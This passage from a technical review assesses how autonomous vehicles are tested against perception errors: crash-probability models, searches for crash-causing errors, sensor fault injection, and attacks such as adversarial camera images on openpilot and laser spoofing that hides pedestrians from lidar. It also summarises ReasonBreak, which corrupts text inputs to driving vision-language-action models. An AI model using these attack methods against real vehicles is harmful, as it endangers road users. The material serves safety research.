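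The crash estimate depends on calibration, which ROC-AUC does not measure. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the detector finds 99% of the obstacles to which the model gives a hit probability of 99%. Halving every predicted miss rate would greatly lower the crash estimate but leave the ROC-AUC unchanged. The typical crash probability of 10^-18 equals the probability of nine independent misses at 1% each. If the true miss rate were 2%, nine misses in a row would be 512 times as likely.

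Normal sampling error in the training data is enough to make the estimated probability of repeated misses very uncertain. Suppose the data include 1,000 cars at the critical distance and the detector missed ten of them. The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The probability of nine misses in a row is more than 100,000 times as high at the upper end of that interval as at the lower end.

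Innes and Ramamoorthy state that their method assumes a well-calibrated model. It also treats misses in successive images as independent in a given situation. The model leaves out false detections, which matters little in this scene because braking too early cannot cause a collision with the car ahead. It also leaves out weather and time of day, which matters more. If glare hid the car ahead for long enough to cause a crash in one braking event in a million, the crash probability would be at least 200 million times the estimate of 5 in 10^15. That estimate covers only independent misses by this error model, so it is a poor guide to how often a real car with this detector would crash.

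*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) addresses the calibration problem by adding confidence intervals to the detection probabilities. Its example is an emergency braking system that uses YOLOv11 in the CARLA simulator. The researchers collected 181,000 detection results from 500 approaches at constant speed and grouped them by distance in 5-metre steps. They then ran the complete braking system 500 times with rendered images to measure a safety probability to compare with the model's. The earlier braking test lacked this direct check, although the check compares the model with a simulator rather than with real driving.

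An error model can also cover the size of an error. Moss, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment*, trained a network on recorded differences between the true and perceived states. For each true state, the network outputs a mixture of bell curves that gives the probability of every possible error. The researchers tested the fit only on artificial noise that followed a bell curve. The network matched this noise much more closely than bell curves with random settings did, but the test does not show how well the network would fit a real detector's errors.

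The failure rates in the same study also need careful interpretation, because they depend on how strongly the search targeted failures. In a scene where a car has to stop on a motorway, 2% of random runs ended in a collision, compared with about 8% in a tree search and at least 98% once the search used a policy trained to cause failures. Moss and colleagues call these rates biased and do not reweight them.

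Another option is to fit the error probabilities to real crash statistics, as Liu and colleagues do for human drivers. They assume that the crash rate is proportional to the probability of each kind of error. This is reasonable if a single error causes the crash, but it would fail badly for a detector that has to miss nine times in a row to cause one, because doubling its miss rate would far more than double the crash rate.

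### Calculating the time between failures

A simpler calculation needs no simulated runs. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, multiply the rate of serious perception errors by the share of time in which such an error would cause a collision:

failure rate = λ_p × p_S.

The mean time between failures (MTBF) is 1 divided by this rate. The full model adds up the results for different speeds, road types and error types, because a missed car and a phantom obstacle are dangerous in different situations.

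Their example covers missed cars on German motorways. From 150 hours of drone recordings, they calculated that drivers spend 19.9% of the time in situations where a miss could cause a collision, such as following a car that is braking. To estimate the error rate, they ran PointPillars on 1.4 hours of lidar recordings from another dataset. It made three misses that could have led to a severe collision, which together lasted 17 images. Counting each image as a separate error gives about 12 errors an hour. Combined with the 19.9% figure, that rate gives an MTBF of 0.4 hours. Human drivers on German motorways average about 130,000 hours between severe accidents.

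Oboril and colleagues present this as an illustration with an academic detector, and the result is very uncertain. If the three misses count as three errors instead of 17, the MTBF rises to 2.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.8 to 11 hours. The formula also assumes that misses are no more common in dangerous situations than in others. Even if every serious miss in this example happened in a dangerous situation, collisions would be only five times as frequent.

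The model can also be used in reverse to calculate the perception quality that a safety target requires. For a target of one severe collision per million hours, Oboril and colleagues calculate that the system can make at most one serious miss per 200,000 hours. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take about 600,000 hours of labelled recordings with no serious misses.

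## Simulation studies that search for errors leading to collisions

To know what to fix, a developer needs an example of a crash and the perception errors that caused it, not just an estimated crash probability. Several research groups search for such examples, usually without calculating how often they would occur.

### Crashes with nearly perfect perception

Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, looked for crashes in which perception seems to work well. They searched for runs with the highest possible perception score that still ended in a collision.

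The search changes the list of objects before it reaches the tracker and the planner. It can remove a vehicle, shift it or rotate it, but it can't add one that isn't there. It first removes one vehicle at a time for the whole run. If the car doesn't crash, the search excludes that vehicle from then on.

For each remaining vehicle, the search shortens the gap in detection by bisection. Suppose a run has 400 time steps and the car crashes if a certain vehicle goes undetected throughout. The search next makes the vehicle undetected only from step 200 onwards. If the car still crashes, the gap can start at step 200 or later, and if it doesn't, the gap has to start earlier. Each run halves the range, so about nine runs find the latest possible start, and at most nine more find the earliest possible end. Trying every combination of start and end would take about 80,000 runs. Bisection is reliable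 here only if lengthening a gap never makes the run safer.

A random search then raises the perception score further. It restores some of the missing detections, adds small errors in position and heading, and keeps the change if the score rises and the car still crashes. Starting the search from perfect perception would not work, because the planner tolerates small errors, so almost none of the first steps would cause a crash.

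Sadeghi and colleagues tested two planners in the CARLA simulator. One uses optimisation to find the best path. The other stays in its lane and sets its speed with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a standard formula for following the car ahead. The other vehicles followed preset trajectories and could not react to the car, but the researchers saw very little difference from a full simulation.

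They used two perception scores, both with a maximum of 1. The nuScenes detection score (NDS) combines average precision with errors in position, size, heading and speed. Their own variant also penalises long gaps in detection:

NDS-t = (NDS + 1 − g)/2,

where g is the largest share of any vehicle's track that is missing in one unbroken gap. The researchers ran a separate search for each score, and the table shows the value that each search reached on its own score. The last two columns describe the errors that remained after the search for a high NDS-t.

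| Planner and task | NDS after the search for a high NDS | NDS-t after the search for a high NDS-t | Missed detections | Average position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM: follow a car | 0.81 | 0.88 | 63 of 473 | 0.55 m |
| IDM: follow a car that overtakes another | 0.94 | 0.98 | 35 of 709 | 0.05 m |
| Optimisation: overtake a stationary car | 0.96 | 0.97 | 2 of 341 | 0.21 m |
| Optimisation: turn right | 0.97 | 0.98 | 6 of 813 | 0.14 m |
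| Optimisation: turn left | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1 of 384 | 0.12 m |

For comparison, the researchers scored the camera-lidar detector BEVFusion on real nuScenes scenes. Most of the crashes had a higher perception score than 99% of those scenes, and most of the crashes found with NDS-t had a higher score than all of them.

A detection score averages over all vehicles and all moments, while a crash can depend on one vehicle during a second or two. Penalising long gaps did not solve this problem. In the overtaking task, the search reduced missed detections from 63 to 2 and caused the crash with position errors instead. Some of these errors were series of small shifts in the same direction, which misled the tracker.

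However, the comparison with real scenes is somewhat unfair to BEVFusion. The simulated scenes contain few vehicles, and the search leaves detection of those not involved in the crash almost perfect, which raises the average score. The first task has only one other vehicle, which may be why its scores are lowest.

### Likely errors and rare crashes

Sadeghi and colleagues also checked whether the errors were realistic, using a perception error model trained on BEVFusion's output. Under this model, the errors had a higher likelihood than at least 95% of the detector's real results on held-out scenes.

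Such crashes may still be rare. The likelihood of one exact sequence of errors is a probability density, so the probability of a crash also depends on how many similar sequences cause one. When the researchers made small random changes to the sequences they had found, the share that still ended in a crash fell quickly, while the perception scores stayed high. Each crash therefore seems to come from a small set of similar sequences among many harmless ones.

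Before the search, Sadeghi and colleagues adjusted the system until 100 random runs of each task, with errors drawn from the same error model, produced no collisions. This result shows with 95% confidence only that the crash probability is below about 3% per run. The true probability could be just under 3% or many orders of magnitude smaller, and the researchers say nobody can calculate it in practice.

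### Errors that fit the whole scene

The error model in that study treats each vehicle separately, so it cannot produce a phantom or give a whole row of parked cars the same wrong heading. *EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2025) introduces a model that can produce both and uses it to search for harmful errors in real traffic scenes.

EMPERROR is a neural network that takes the true objects in a scene and a map, and outputs a list of objects like the one a detector would produce. Its errors depend on hidden random numbers, 32 for each possible object, so the same scene can produce different errors. During training, one part of the network uses the detector's real output to estimate which hidden numbers would reproduce it. Another part learns to predict the range of those numbers from the scene alone, and it replaces the first part after training, when no detector output is available.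 The network also has 128 extra slots for phantoms, which are objects that a detector reports but that don't exist.

Hanselmann and colleagues trained versions of EMPERROR to imitate three camera-based detectors. They compared the precision of the real and imitated detections at different levels of recall, the share of true objects found. EMPERROR's mismatch in precision was 15% to 32% smaller than that of the best simpler model they tried. EMPERROR was no better than the simpler models at imitating heading errors.

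The search for harmful errors starts from the average hidden numbers for a scene and passes the resulting object list to the planner. For up to 100 steps, it then changes the numbers in the direction that brings the planned path closer to another road user, keeping each number within κ standard deviations of its average. Calculating this direction requires access to the planner's internals, whereas Sadeghi and colleagues' search only needs to run the planner.

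The tested planner learned from recordings of human drivers and plans three seconds ahead. The table gives the percentage of scenes in which its planned path hit something.

| Imitated detector | Real detector output | EMPERROR, average errors | Search, κ = 1 | Search, κ = 2 | Search, κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.40 | 3.56 | 4.27 | 5.09 | 5.88 |
| BEVFormer | 3.20 | 3.36 | 4.47 | 5.27 | 6.20 |
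| StreamPETR | 3.40 | 3.58 | 4.77 | 5.35 | 6.28 |

Hanselmann and colleagues report that the search raised the collision rate by up to 85% in relative terms, from 3.36% to 6.20%, or about three more collisions per 100 scenes. Even the widest search produced no collisions in roughly 94% of scenes. The planner was also poor to begin with, since it planned a collision in more than 3% of scenes with ordinary detector output.

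The test was open-loop, so the car never drove the planned path. The collisions are between that path and the recorded movements of other road users. The search mostly found errors that made the planner brake suddenly or accelerate in stationary traffic. A car that brakes for a single faulty plan may lose little speed before the next plan corrects it.

The harmful errors were similar in size to the detector's real errors on the same recordings, or smaller. But that comparison was made separately for each kind of error, so it wouldn't reveal an unusual combination of ordinary errors. The limit κ also applies to each hidden number separately. If all 32 numbers for one object were 3 standard deviations from their averages, the combination would be more than 10^55 times less likely than a typical one. The search penalizes unlikely combinations, which should keep it away from such extremes, but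 Hanselmann and colleagues don't report how probable the harmful errors were.

### A commercial truck planner

The planners in these two studies are research software. By contrast, *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a commercial planner for self-driving trucks, done in cooperation with Torc Robotics. In the simulated scene, a vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a motorway while errors distort that vehicle's perceived position.

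The noise model draws these errors from a bell curve that widens with distance. The standard deviation along the road is 1 metre plus 2% of the distance, or 2 metres for a vehicle 50 metres ahead. The sideways standard deviation is about 0.2 metres. Warner and colleagues intend this noise as an upper bound on the errors of a sensor that meets its specification.

With a simple IDM planner, 40.1% of random runs ended in a collision. The commercial planner had no collisions in 2,000 random runs, which took 26 hours. The researchers then tried two search methods.

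The first method, adaptive stress testing, uses a reward that favours likely noise and penalises runs without a collision. After training for 1,000 runs, it caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 further runs. The noise it had learned also caused a collision in all 200 runs where the vehicle cut in 5 metres closer or 5 metres further away.

The second was diffusion-based failure sampling. A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to turn random numbers into new examples resembling its training data, by removing the randomness in small steps. Image generators often work this way. Here, each example is a complete sequence of position errors for one run. The method works in rounds:

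1. It starts with 500 sequences drawn from the noise model, simulates them and records how close the truck came to the other vehicle in each run.
2. It keeps the 30% of sequences with the smallest distances and trains the diffusion model on them.
3. The diffusion model generates 500 new sequences, and the method simulates, selects and trains again.

This resembles the cross-entropy method, but a diffusion model can represent several very different kinds of sequence at once, so it is less likely to settle on one kind of failure. Warner and colleagues could run only two rounds of training because total simulation time was limited.

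| Method | Runs | Share ending in a collision | Average log-probability of the noise in collisions | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2,000 | 0% | – | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.02 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | $0.52 |

Adaptive stress testing found collisions with far less computation than diffusion-based sampling, but it relied on very unlikely noise. Its noise sequences were typically around 10^600 times less likely, based on a difference of about 1,380 in log-probability. This comparison is rough because the log-probability also depends on how long a run lasts before the collision. Nearly all collisions from adaptive stress testing followed one pattern, while diffusion-based sampling found more varied collisions using noise about as likely as ordinary random noise.

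Diffusion-based sampling produced nine collisions and ten near misses, in which the truck came within 1.5 seconds of a collision. Warner and colleagues judged four of the collisions unavoidable because preventing them would have required braking harder than 7 m/s², which the truck cannot do. They attributed the other five to the planner because the truck could have braked hard enough to prevent them.

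However, "unavoidable" describes only the last moments before the collision. On average, the required braking exceeded 7 m/s² only 0.23 seconds before the collision, while the first warning sign, a time to collision below 1.5 seconds, appeared 2.24 seconds before. A truck with correct information might have braked earlier and avoided some of the four collisions.

### Why the percentages are not crash rates

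Neither 94.6% nor 3.1% describes how often the truck would crash. Let μ be the probability of a crash in this scene under the noise model, and p(x) the probability of noise sequence x. Among sequences that cause a crash, x then has the probability

p(x | crash) = p(x)/μ.

Both methods try to sample from this distribution. A perfect search would draw every sequence from it, so every run would end in a collision, whether μ is one in ten thousand or one in a trillion. The percentage of runs that end in a collision therefore measures how well the search works.

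In Warner and colleagues' preliminary tests, the share of runs with a collision depended heavily on the search settings. When they raised the learning rate of adaptive stress testing from 0.0003 to 0.001, the share fell from 96% to 3%, with the same truck, scene and noise model. Lowering the penalty for runs without a collision from 10,000 to 500 reduced it to 45%.

Warner and colleagues did not reweight the collisions to estimate μ. Their only evidence about μ is the 2,000 random runs, which put it below about 0.15% with 95% confidence. This limit applies only to a single motorway scene in which a vehicle cuts in.

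### Grouping the failures

Several hundred collisions are hard to examine one by one, so Warner and colleagues looked for common patterns with principal component analysis. This method treats each noise sequence as a long list of numbers and finds the patterns that account for most of the differences between the lists. Any sequence is then approximately

x ≈ m + c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_k v_k,

where m is the average sequence, v₁ to v_k are the patterns, and c₁ to c_k indicate how strongly each pattern is present. A few patterns are enough if the failures are similar.

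Warner and colleagues applied this to 300 collisions found by adaptive stress testing. They grouped similar patterns and found three groups. From each group they reconstructed a typical noise sequence, and replaying these sequences caused collisions in every scene they tried. The patterns were strongest just before the collision, so developers can examine those moments first. Sideways errors were similar in all the collisions, but errors along the road varied more, and the first three patterns explained only 40% of the variation.

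The reconstructed sequences also exposed a flaw in the search. The noise has to shift the other vehicle's perceived position to the left to cause a collision, but the sequences also contained an unnecessary shift to the right beforehand. Warner and colleagues attribute the rightward shift to the way adaptive stress testing maximizes reward. A developer who tried to fix the planner's response to that shift would be addressing a side effect of the search.

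The three groups also probably don't cover all the ways the planner can fail, because they come from the method whose collisions varied little. Diffusion-based sampling produced nine collisions, too few to group reliably, but a longer run could provide enough at about 50 cents per collision.

### Faults in combined camera and lidar data

Changing the object list doesn't show whether a real sensor fault would produce that change. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, altered the simulated sensor data instead. They tested Baidu Apollo, a driving system used in commercial services, which processes camera and lidar data separately and then combines the results. Their method, FADE, models 16 camera faults and 8 lidar faults, such as raindrops on the lens and a lidar knocked out of position.

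FADE runs each scenario with and without the fault and counts a violation only if the fault-free run was safe. Like the measure w in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, this separates the effect of the error from the danger of the scene. A genetic algorithm then adjusts the fault, such as the length, angle and transparency of raindrop streaks. It combines and modifies the most harmful versions, judged by how much the fault shortens the time to a collision and how far it moves the car from its normal path.

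The researchers ran 100 scenarios for each fault and repeated the experiment ten times. The table gives the average number of violations for faults that affect both sensors.

| Fault | In the camera | In the lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor tilted | 0.6 | 95.0 |
| Sensor displaced | 0.6 | 90.6 |
| Strong light | 28.1 | 65.7 |
| Rain or snow on the sensor | 10.2 (rain), 22.6 (snow) | 85.8 |

The mildest lidar fault, noise from a faulty circuit, caused more violations (51.0) than the worst camera fault, a broken lens (34.2). Tian and colleagues explain that Apollo relies on lidar for the positions of obstacles, so the camera cannot correct a lidar that points the wrong way. In the experiment with the altered traffic cone, BEVFusion also depended more on lidar than on the camera, but DeepInteraction did not.

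FADE counts a run as a violation if the car collides, blocks another road user, breaks the speed limit, runs a red light or fails to reach its destination. A slight red tint in the camera image, for instance, made Apollo mistake a green light for a red one and stop. With a yellow tint, it mistook a yellow light for a green one and drove on. Tian and colleagues did not assess how severe the violations were.

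The numbers also depend on how the faults are modelled. When the researchers repeated part of the experiment with fault models from an existing corruption benchmark, using the same scenarios and search, misaligned sensors caused 52.5 violations instead of 95.9, and rain on both sensors caused 25.8 instead of 38.7. The severity range allowed for each fault also matters, because almost any fault becomes dangerous if the search can make it severe enough. The table therefore ranks the faults fairly only if their ranges are equally realistic, and FADE assigns no probability to any fault.

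### False perceptions at an intersection

Many different sensor faults can lead to the same mistake, such as failing to detect a car. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore insert the mistakes directly between perception and the planner. They define six types of these mistakes, which they call hallucinations. In their simulation, a car has to find a gap between five vehicles with the right of way at an intersection without traffic lights.

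The researchers completed 8,695 normal runs and 9,661 runs set up for false perceptions. Their regression results imply that about 1.3% of the normal runs and 3.9% of the others ended in a collision. The effect depended on the type:

| False perception | Odds of a collision relative to normal runs |
|---|---|
| A vehicle is missing | 5.2 |
| Part of the view is blocked | 4.9 |
| All vehicles appear at the wrong angle | 2.5 |
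| A phantom vehicle appears | 2.2 |
| Information arrives late | 1.8 |
| All vehicles appear at the wrong distance | 1.5 (could be chance) |

These figures varied greatly with the details of the scene. Rotating the perceived positions by 25 degrees to the right raised the odds of a collision 7.2-fold, while rotating them to the left had no clear effect. A delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds, but one of 0.29 seconds had no clear effect. When the missing or phantom vehicle was the third in line, collisions were less frequent than in normal runs. Nascimento and colleagues suspect that a different traffic direction or different speeds would change such results.

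The figures also understate the danger of a false perception when one occurs. In half of the set-ups, the simulator decided at the start of each run whether to insert the false perception for the whole run. The probability was 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%, an average of 18.2%, so more than four in five of these runs contained no false perception. Affected and unaffected runs together still had 3.9 times the normal odds of a collision. If the unaffected runs crashed as often as normal ones, about 20% of the affected runs must have ended in a collision.

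In the same set-ups, the average minimum distance to other vehicles was also 1.73 metres shorter than the normal 8.62 metres, which false perceptions alone cannot explain. They affected 18.2% of these runs, so even a distance of zero in every affected run would have lowered the average by only 1.57 metres. Something else must have differed between the normal runs and the rest, which makes the comparison of collision rates less certain too. Comparing only the runs set up for false perceptions avoids this problem. Among these, the odds of a collision were about 13 times higher with a 50% probability of a false perception than with a 1% probability.

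### Driving models without an object list

A tester of an end-to-end model has to disturb its inputs and watch how it drives, because the model has no object list from which the tester could remove a car.

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested two end-to-end driving models, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA simulator. Both models use cameras and lidar, but only the camera images were disturbed. There were three kinds of disturbance: blur, which an attacker can cause by aiming sound at a camera's image stabiliser; coloured strips from electromagnetic interference; and small image changes designed to make detectors report objects that aren't there.

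The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. The models processed 20 images a second on a single route of 1,130 metres with dense traffic.

| Images blurred | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74 |
| Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
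| Every 4th | 18 | 26 |
| All | 0.1 | 1.5 |

Transfuser completed the route with every 11th image blurred, and its score of 36 corresponds to the penalty for two collisions with vehicles (0.6 × 0.6). With every 4th image blurred, it hit two vehicles and a pedestrian. Blurring fewer than two images a second was enough to cause collisions, even though the lidar data were intact. Interfuser's score of 70 corresponds to running one red light, with no collisions. Its safety controller, which restricts its commands, probably helped, but also made it so slow that it ran out of time on the undisturbed route.

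The other disturbances had no such regular effect. With severe coloured strips in every image, Transfuser committed no infractions but scored only 0.3 because it hardly moved. With the strips in every 4th image it drove perfectly, but with the strips in every 11th it hit three vehicles. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the strips matter only when they cover something important at the wrong moment. Whether that happens on a single route is largely luck, so we can't tell from these scores which disturbance is more dangerous. The study also has no noise model, since it treats the disturbances as attacks.

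The results don't show why the models crashed. Blur might have hidden a vehicle, or the model might have detected the vehicle and still chosen the wrong action. With a separate object list, a tester could check which happened.

Vision-language-action models take camera images and text as input, and some write a short explanation, such as a plan to slow down for the vehicle ahead, before they output a path. If the explanation determined the path, a tester could check it for missing objects. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) tested the link between explanation and path in two NVIDIA models, Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5. They corrupted only the text input, with scrambled words, random capitals and wrong characters.

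In closed-loop simulations of 50 recorded scenes, the corrupted text made Alpamayo 1 deviate from its course in 72% of scenes and Alpamayo 1.5 in 48%. These figures are for sustained deviations beyond what the model showed with clean text, not collisions. The models' explanations changed in 40% to 62% of scenes, depending on the model and which part of the explanation the researchers compared.

The explanations and the paths were only weakly related. In open-loop tests, where the researchers could try many corruptions per scene, they changed Alpamayo 1's explanation in 84% of cases. In those cases, the share of planned paths that led to a collision fell slightly, from 8.6% to 7.7%. When they selected corruptions that worsened the path itself, the share rose from 9.8% to 15.6%. An explanation that mentions the car ahead is therefore weak evidence that the planned path takes it into account,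 and a wrong explanation need not mean a dangerous path. The images were intact throughout, so the study did not test how these models respond to glare or a blocked camera.

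## Tests on a real car with altered sensor data

A real car may react differently to altered sensor data than a simulated one. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco altered camera images and lidar scans while a full-size car drove along a public street. They had already made the same changes to recordings, so the study also shows how well tests on recorded data predict what happens on the road.

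### One car and two driving systems

The researchers tested two driving systems on a Volkswagen Passat. The car drove at 20 km/h on a 450-metre street with three curves, no lane markings and parked cars that partly blocked its lane.

The camera system is a small neural network that converts each image directly into a steering command. It has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, and was trained on 292,000 images recorded during 150 drives.

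The lidar system, Autoware Mini, works in separate stages. It removes the points on the ground, groups the remaining points that lie close together and draws a box around each group. A planner then uses a map to steer around the boxes. The car gets its position from a satellite and inertial system accurate to about 2 centimetres.

The researchers tried 41 changes to the camera images at five severities each and 31 changes to the lidar scans at three severities each, for a total of 298 settings. They applied every setting to a 128-second recording, then ran them all on the car's computers to measure their speed. The recording contains 30 images and 5 scans per second, so the software had 33 milliseconds to alter each image and 200 milliseconds to alter each scan.

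The 36 camera changes and 20 lidar changes that met these limits went on to the street. The researchers started with the highest severity and tried milder ones only after a failure. This took 119 runs, about one for each setting they tried. They sorted the failures into five classes:

- steering too erratic for the run to start
- too little steering in a bend
- too much steering
- leaving the road on a straight section
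- collision with a fixed obstacle, such as a parked car

Fifteen of the 36 camera changes and 16 of the 20 lidar changes caused a failure at one or more severities. The camera failures varied, while most of the lidar failures were collisions.

### Detection scores and driving results

The lidar system's offline score is the share of original detections that remain after the change. The table gives the average over all severities for six of the changes.

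| Change to the lidar data | Detections kept | Result on the street |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower field of view | 38% | Finished at the lowest severity, collided at the other two |
| Random thinning | 74% | Finished at the highest severity |
| Fewer laser beams | 75% | Finished at the lowest severity, collided at the other two |
| A different form of thinning | 97% | Finished at the lowest severity, collided at the other two |
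| Some points on vehicles removed | 97% | Finished at the highest severity |
| Uniform noise added to points on vehicles | 97% | Collided at all three severities |

Random thinning and the loss of laser beams removed about the same share of detections, but only the loss of beams led to collisions. The two changes that affected only the points on vehicles also had nearly equal scores but opposite results. Sadeghi and colleagues had found crashes in simulation despite high perception scores, and the Passat results show a similar mismatch between scores and collisions on a real street.

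For the camera system, the score is the mean squared change in the steering command. JPEG compression scored 0.35 and made the car oversteer at the three highest severities. Artificial raindrops scored 0.80, yet the car finished the route at the highest severity. A high-pass filter scored only 0.10, but at the highest severity the car collided after 96% of the route. One reason for this mismatch is that brief errors have little effect on an average. All but one of the camera changes shifted the steering command by more than a sixth of a turn of the wheel in at least one image.

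The offline scores still correlated somewhat with failure on the street. The rank correlation was 0.56 for the camera system and 0.40 for the lidar system, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco also found no overlap between the five worst camera settings offline and the five worst on the street. This means little because each setting had only about one run, so the failure rate is usually 0 or 1 and dozens of settings tie for the worst.

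### Objects that vanish between scans

During the lidar runs, vehicles briefly disappeared from the detections and then reappeared. The researchers think that even a short gap can cause a collision and that repeated gaps prevent the planner from settling on a path. At 20 km/h, the test car travels 1.1 metres between scans. If a parked car appears in 50 scans, a 3% miss rate means only one or two misses, but they may come just as the test car has to steer around it.

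The data support this explanation only in part. The study doesn't report how often vehicles vanished or for how long. It reports the share of nearby vehicles that the system detected while driving, but only for runs without a failure, where the share was at least 94%, so it gives no figure for the noise that caused a collision every time.

The researchers also point out that under several of the alterations, the car strayed further from its normal path in failed runs than in successful ones. With uniform noise on the whole scan, the average deviation was 2.77 metres in successful runs and 4.85 metres in failed ones. But the failed runs had stronger noise, which could itself increase the deviation. When the noise affected only vehicles, the average deviation before the collision was 0.90 metres, hardly more than the 0.80 metres in the successful run with random thinning.

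Phantom objects are another possible cause. Noise scatters points around a parked car, which could create extra boxes or make existing ones too large, and the offline scores don't count either error. Delay is less likely, because adding the noise to vehicles took no longer than cutting regions out of the whole scan (both took 115 milliseconds per scan), and the car finished the run with regions cut out at the highest severity.

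### Weather effects that were too slow

Eleven lidar changes took too long to run on the moving car, including all six detailed weather simulations. The researchers therefore wrote faster approximations, in which a point at distance d survives with probability

P(d) = e^(−αd),

where α sets the severity. If α is 0.01 per metre, for example, 90% of the points at 10 metres survive and 61% of those at 50 metres. The approximations also add false points near the car to imitate reflections from drops or flakes.

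| Weather | Detailed simulations: time per scan | Detections kept | Approximation: time per scan | Detections kept | Approximation on the street |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 0.9 to 36 s | 35% to 96% | 0.002 s | 89% | Finished only at the lowest severity |
| Rain | 0.9 s | 96% | 0.002 s | 91% | Failed at every severity |
| Fog | 0.4 to 0.6 s | 88% to 95% | 0.002 s | 77% | Failed at every severity |

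For rain and fog, the approximations removed more detections than the detailed simulations did, but they are not necessarily more realistic. The three detailed snow simulations also differed widely from each other in their results. The researchers did not compare the approximations or the detailed simulations with lidar scans from real bad weather, so the collisions in artificial fog are weak evidence of how the car would drive in real fog.

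Five camera effects were too slow as well, among them fog and rain.

### Training on altered images

The researchers also fine-tuned the steering network on its original images plus one altered copy of each. They then tested the original and the fine-tuned network on the car, with three drives each in normal conditions, on a wet road, in sun glare, and with raindrops or mud on the windscreen.

The fine-tuned network completed all 15 runs. The original completed all three in normal conditions and one of three on the wet road, but none of the nine with glare, raindrops or mud. Across the four difficult conditions, the fine-tuned network completed 12 of 12 runs and the original completed 1 of 12, a difference far too large to be chance. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the altered images, because the researchers did not test a network with the same amount of extra training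 on unaltered images.

These runs also allow a comparison between artificial and real weather. Artificial glare and real glare both made the original network fail. Artificial raindrops did not, even at the highest severity, but real raindrops ended all three runs. The routes differed slightly, which may explain part of this. Still, a tester who relied on the artificial raindrops would have missed a serious weakness. Altered images can apparently be useful for training even when they don't accurately predict how often a system fails.

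### Consequences for choosing tests

A risk estimate trained on detection accuracy would have ranked these lidar tests badly. Six of the 20 lidar changes caused a failure at every severity, but only two of those six were among the ten changes that removed the most detections, so a tester who ran only those ten would have missed the other four. The ranking is slightly better at finding changes that cause at least one failure: nine of the top ten did, compared with seven of the remaining ten.

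A failure predictor would therefore need to learn from driving results, and location may be a useful input. Many of the lidar collisions happened at one place early in the route, whatever the type of change, and the camera failures clustered in five places. The Passat study did not try altering the data only on the approach to such places, but testers could do this, much as they can use the measure w to target error-sensitive states.

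With so few runs, chance may explain some of the contrasts. On the wet road, the original network failed twice and finished once under the same conditions, so a single run can easily give a misleading result. The contrast between random thinning and noise on vehicles rests on one successful run with thinning and three collisions with noise. If all four runs were equally likely to fail and only one succeeded, there would be a one in four chance that it was the thinning run.

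All the runs also took place on one street at one speed, and the steering network had been trained on that street. The network is tiny by current standards, and the lidar system finds objects by grouping points instead of using a trained detector. A modern system might fail under different changes to the sensor data, but its detection scores would probably still be a poor guide to how well it drives.

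Comparable experiments are rare. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies of the difference between simulation and reality, and found that only 61 reported more than one kind of measure, such as both perception accuracy and driving behaviour. Some physical tests use model cars. *Beyond Crash* (2026), for example, tested its attack on indoor tracks with a Donkey Car, a small hobby vehicle.

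### Attacks on openpilot and Autoware

Openpilot is open-source driver-assistance software that can run on ordinary cars. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) describes an attack that alters the camera image inside the software so that the car ahead appears further away. The attack uses a simple risk estimate to decide when to start: the car must be within about 2 to 3 seconds of the one ahead and driving faster than it.

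In simulation without safety systems, the attack caused a collision in all 1,000 runs. Using the same kind of altered image at random times caused a collision in 3.5% of runs, and using random changes at the chosen times caused one in 0.7%. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the value of timing, because the randomly timed attacks lasted at most 2.5 seconds, while the others could continue for as long as the situation remained dangerous.

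The researchers then installed openpilot in a Lexus. On the road, the attack increased the estimated distance to the car ahead by 15.3 metres on average. For a closed-loop test, they built a dummy car from plastic pipe, attached a picture of a car's rear and moved it with two remote-controlled robots. The Lexus followed the dummy at about 5 mph without the attack, but hit it when attacked, even though automatic emergency braking had activated.

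The attack therefore worked on a real car as well as in simulation, but it requires access to the software and an image computed for that network. Random noise has much less effect. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested changes to the image of the car ahead in recorded video. Random noise shifted openpilot's distance estimate by at most 0.30 metres on average, compared with up to 34 metres for an optimised change.

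A lidar attack can work from outside the car. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues aimed a laser at the lidar of an approaching vehicle. At 60 km/h, this hid a pedestrian in at least 96% of cases until the vehicle was 20 metres away. They measured only detection in those runs. In a separate test, the driving software Autoware.ai controlled a vehicle at 5 km/h. The vehicle stopped 7 metres before an inflatable car when the laser was off and ran into it when the laser was on. Like the Passat's lidar system, the software detected objects by grouping points.

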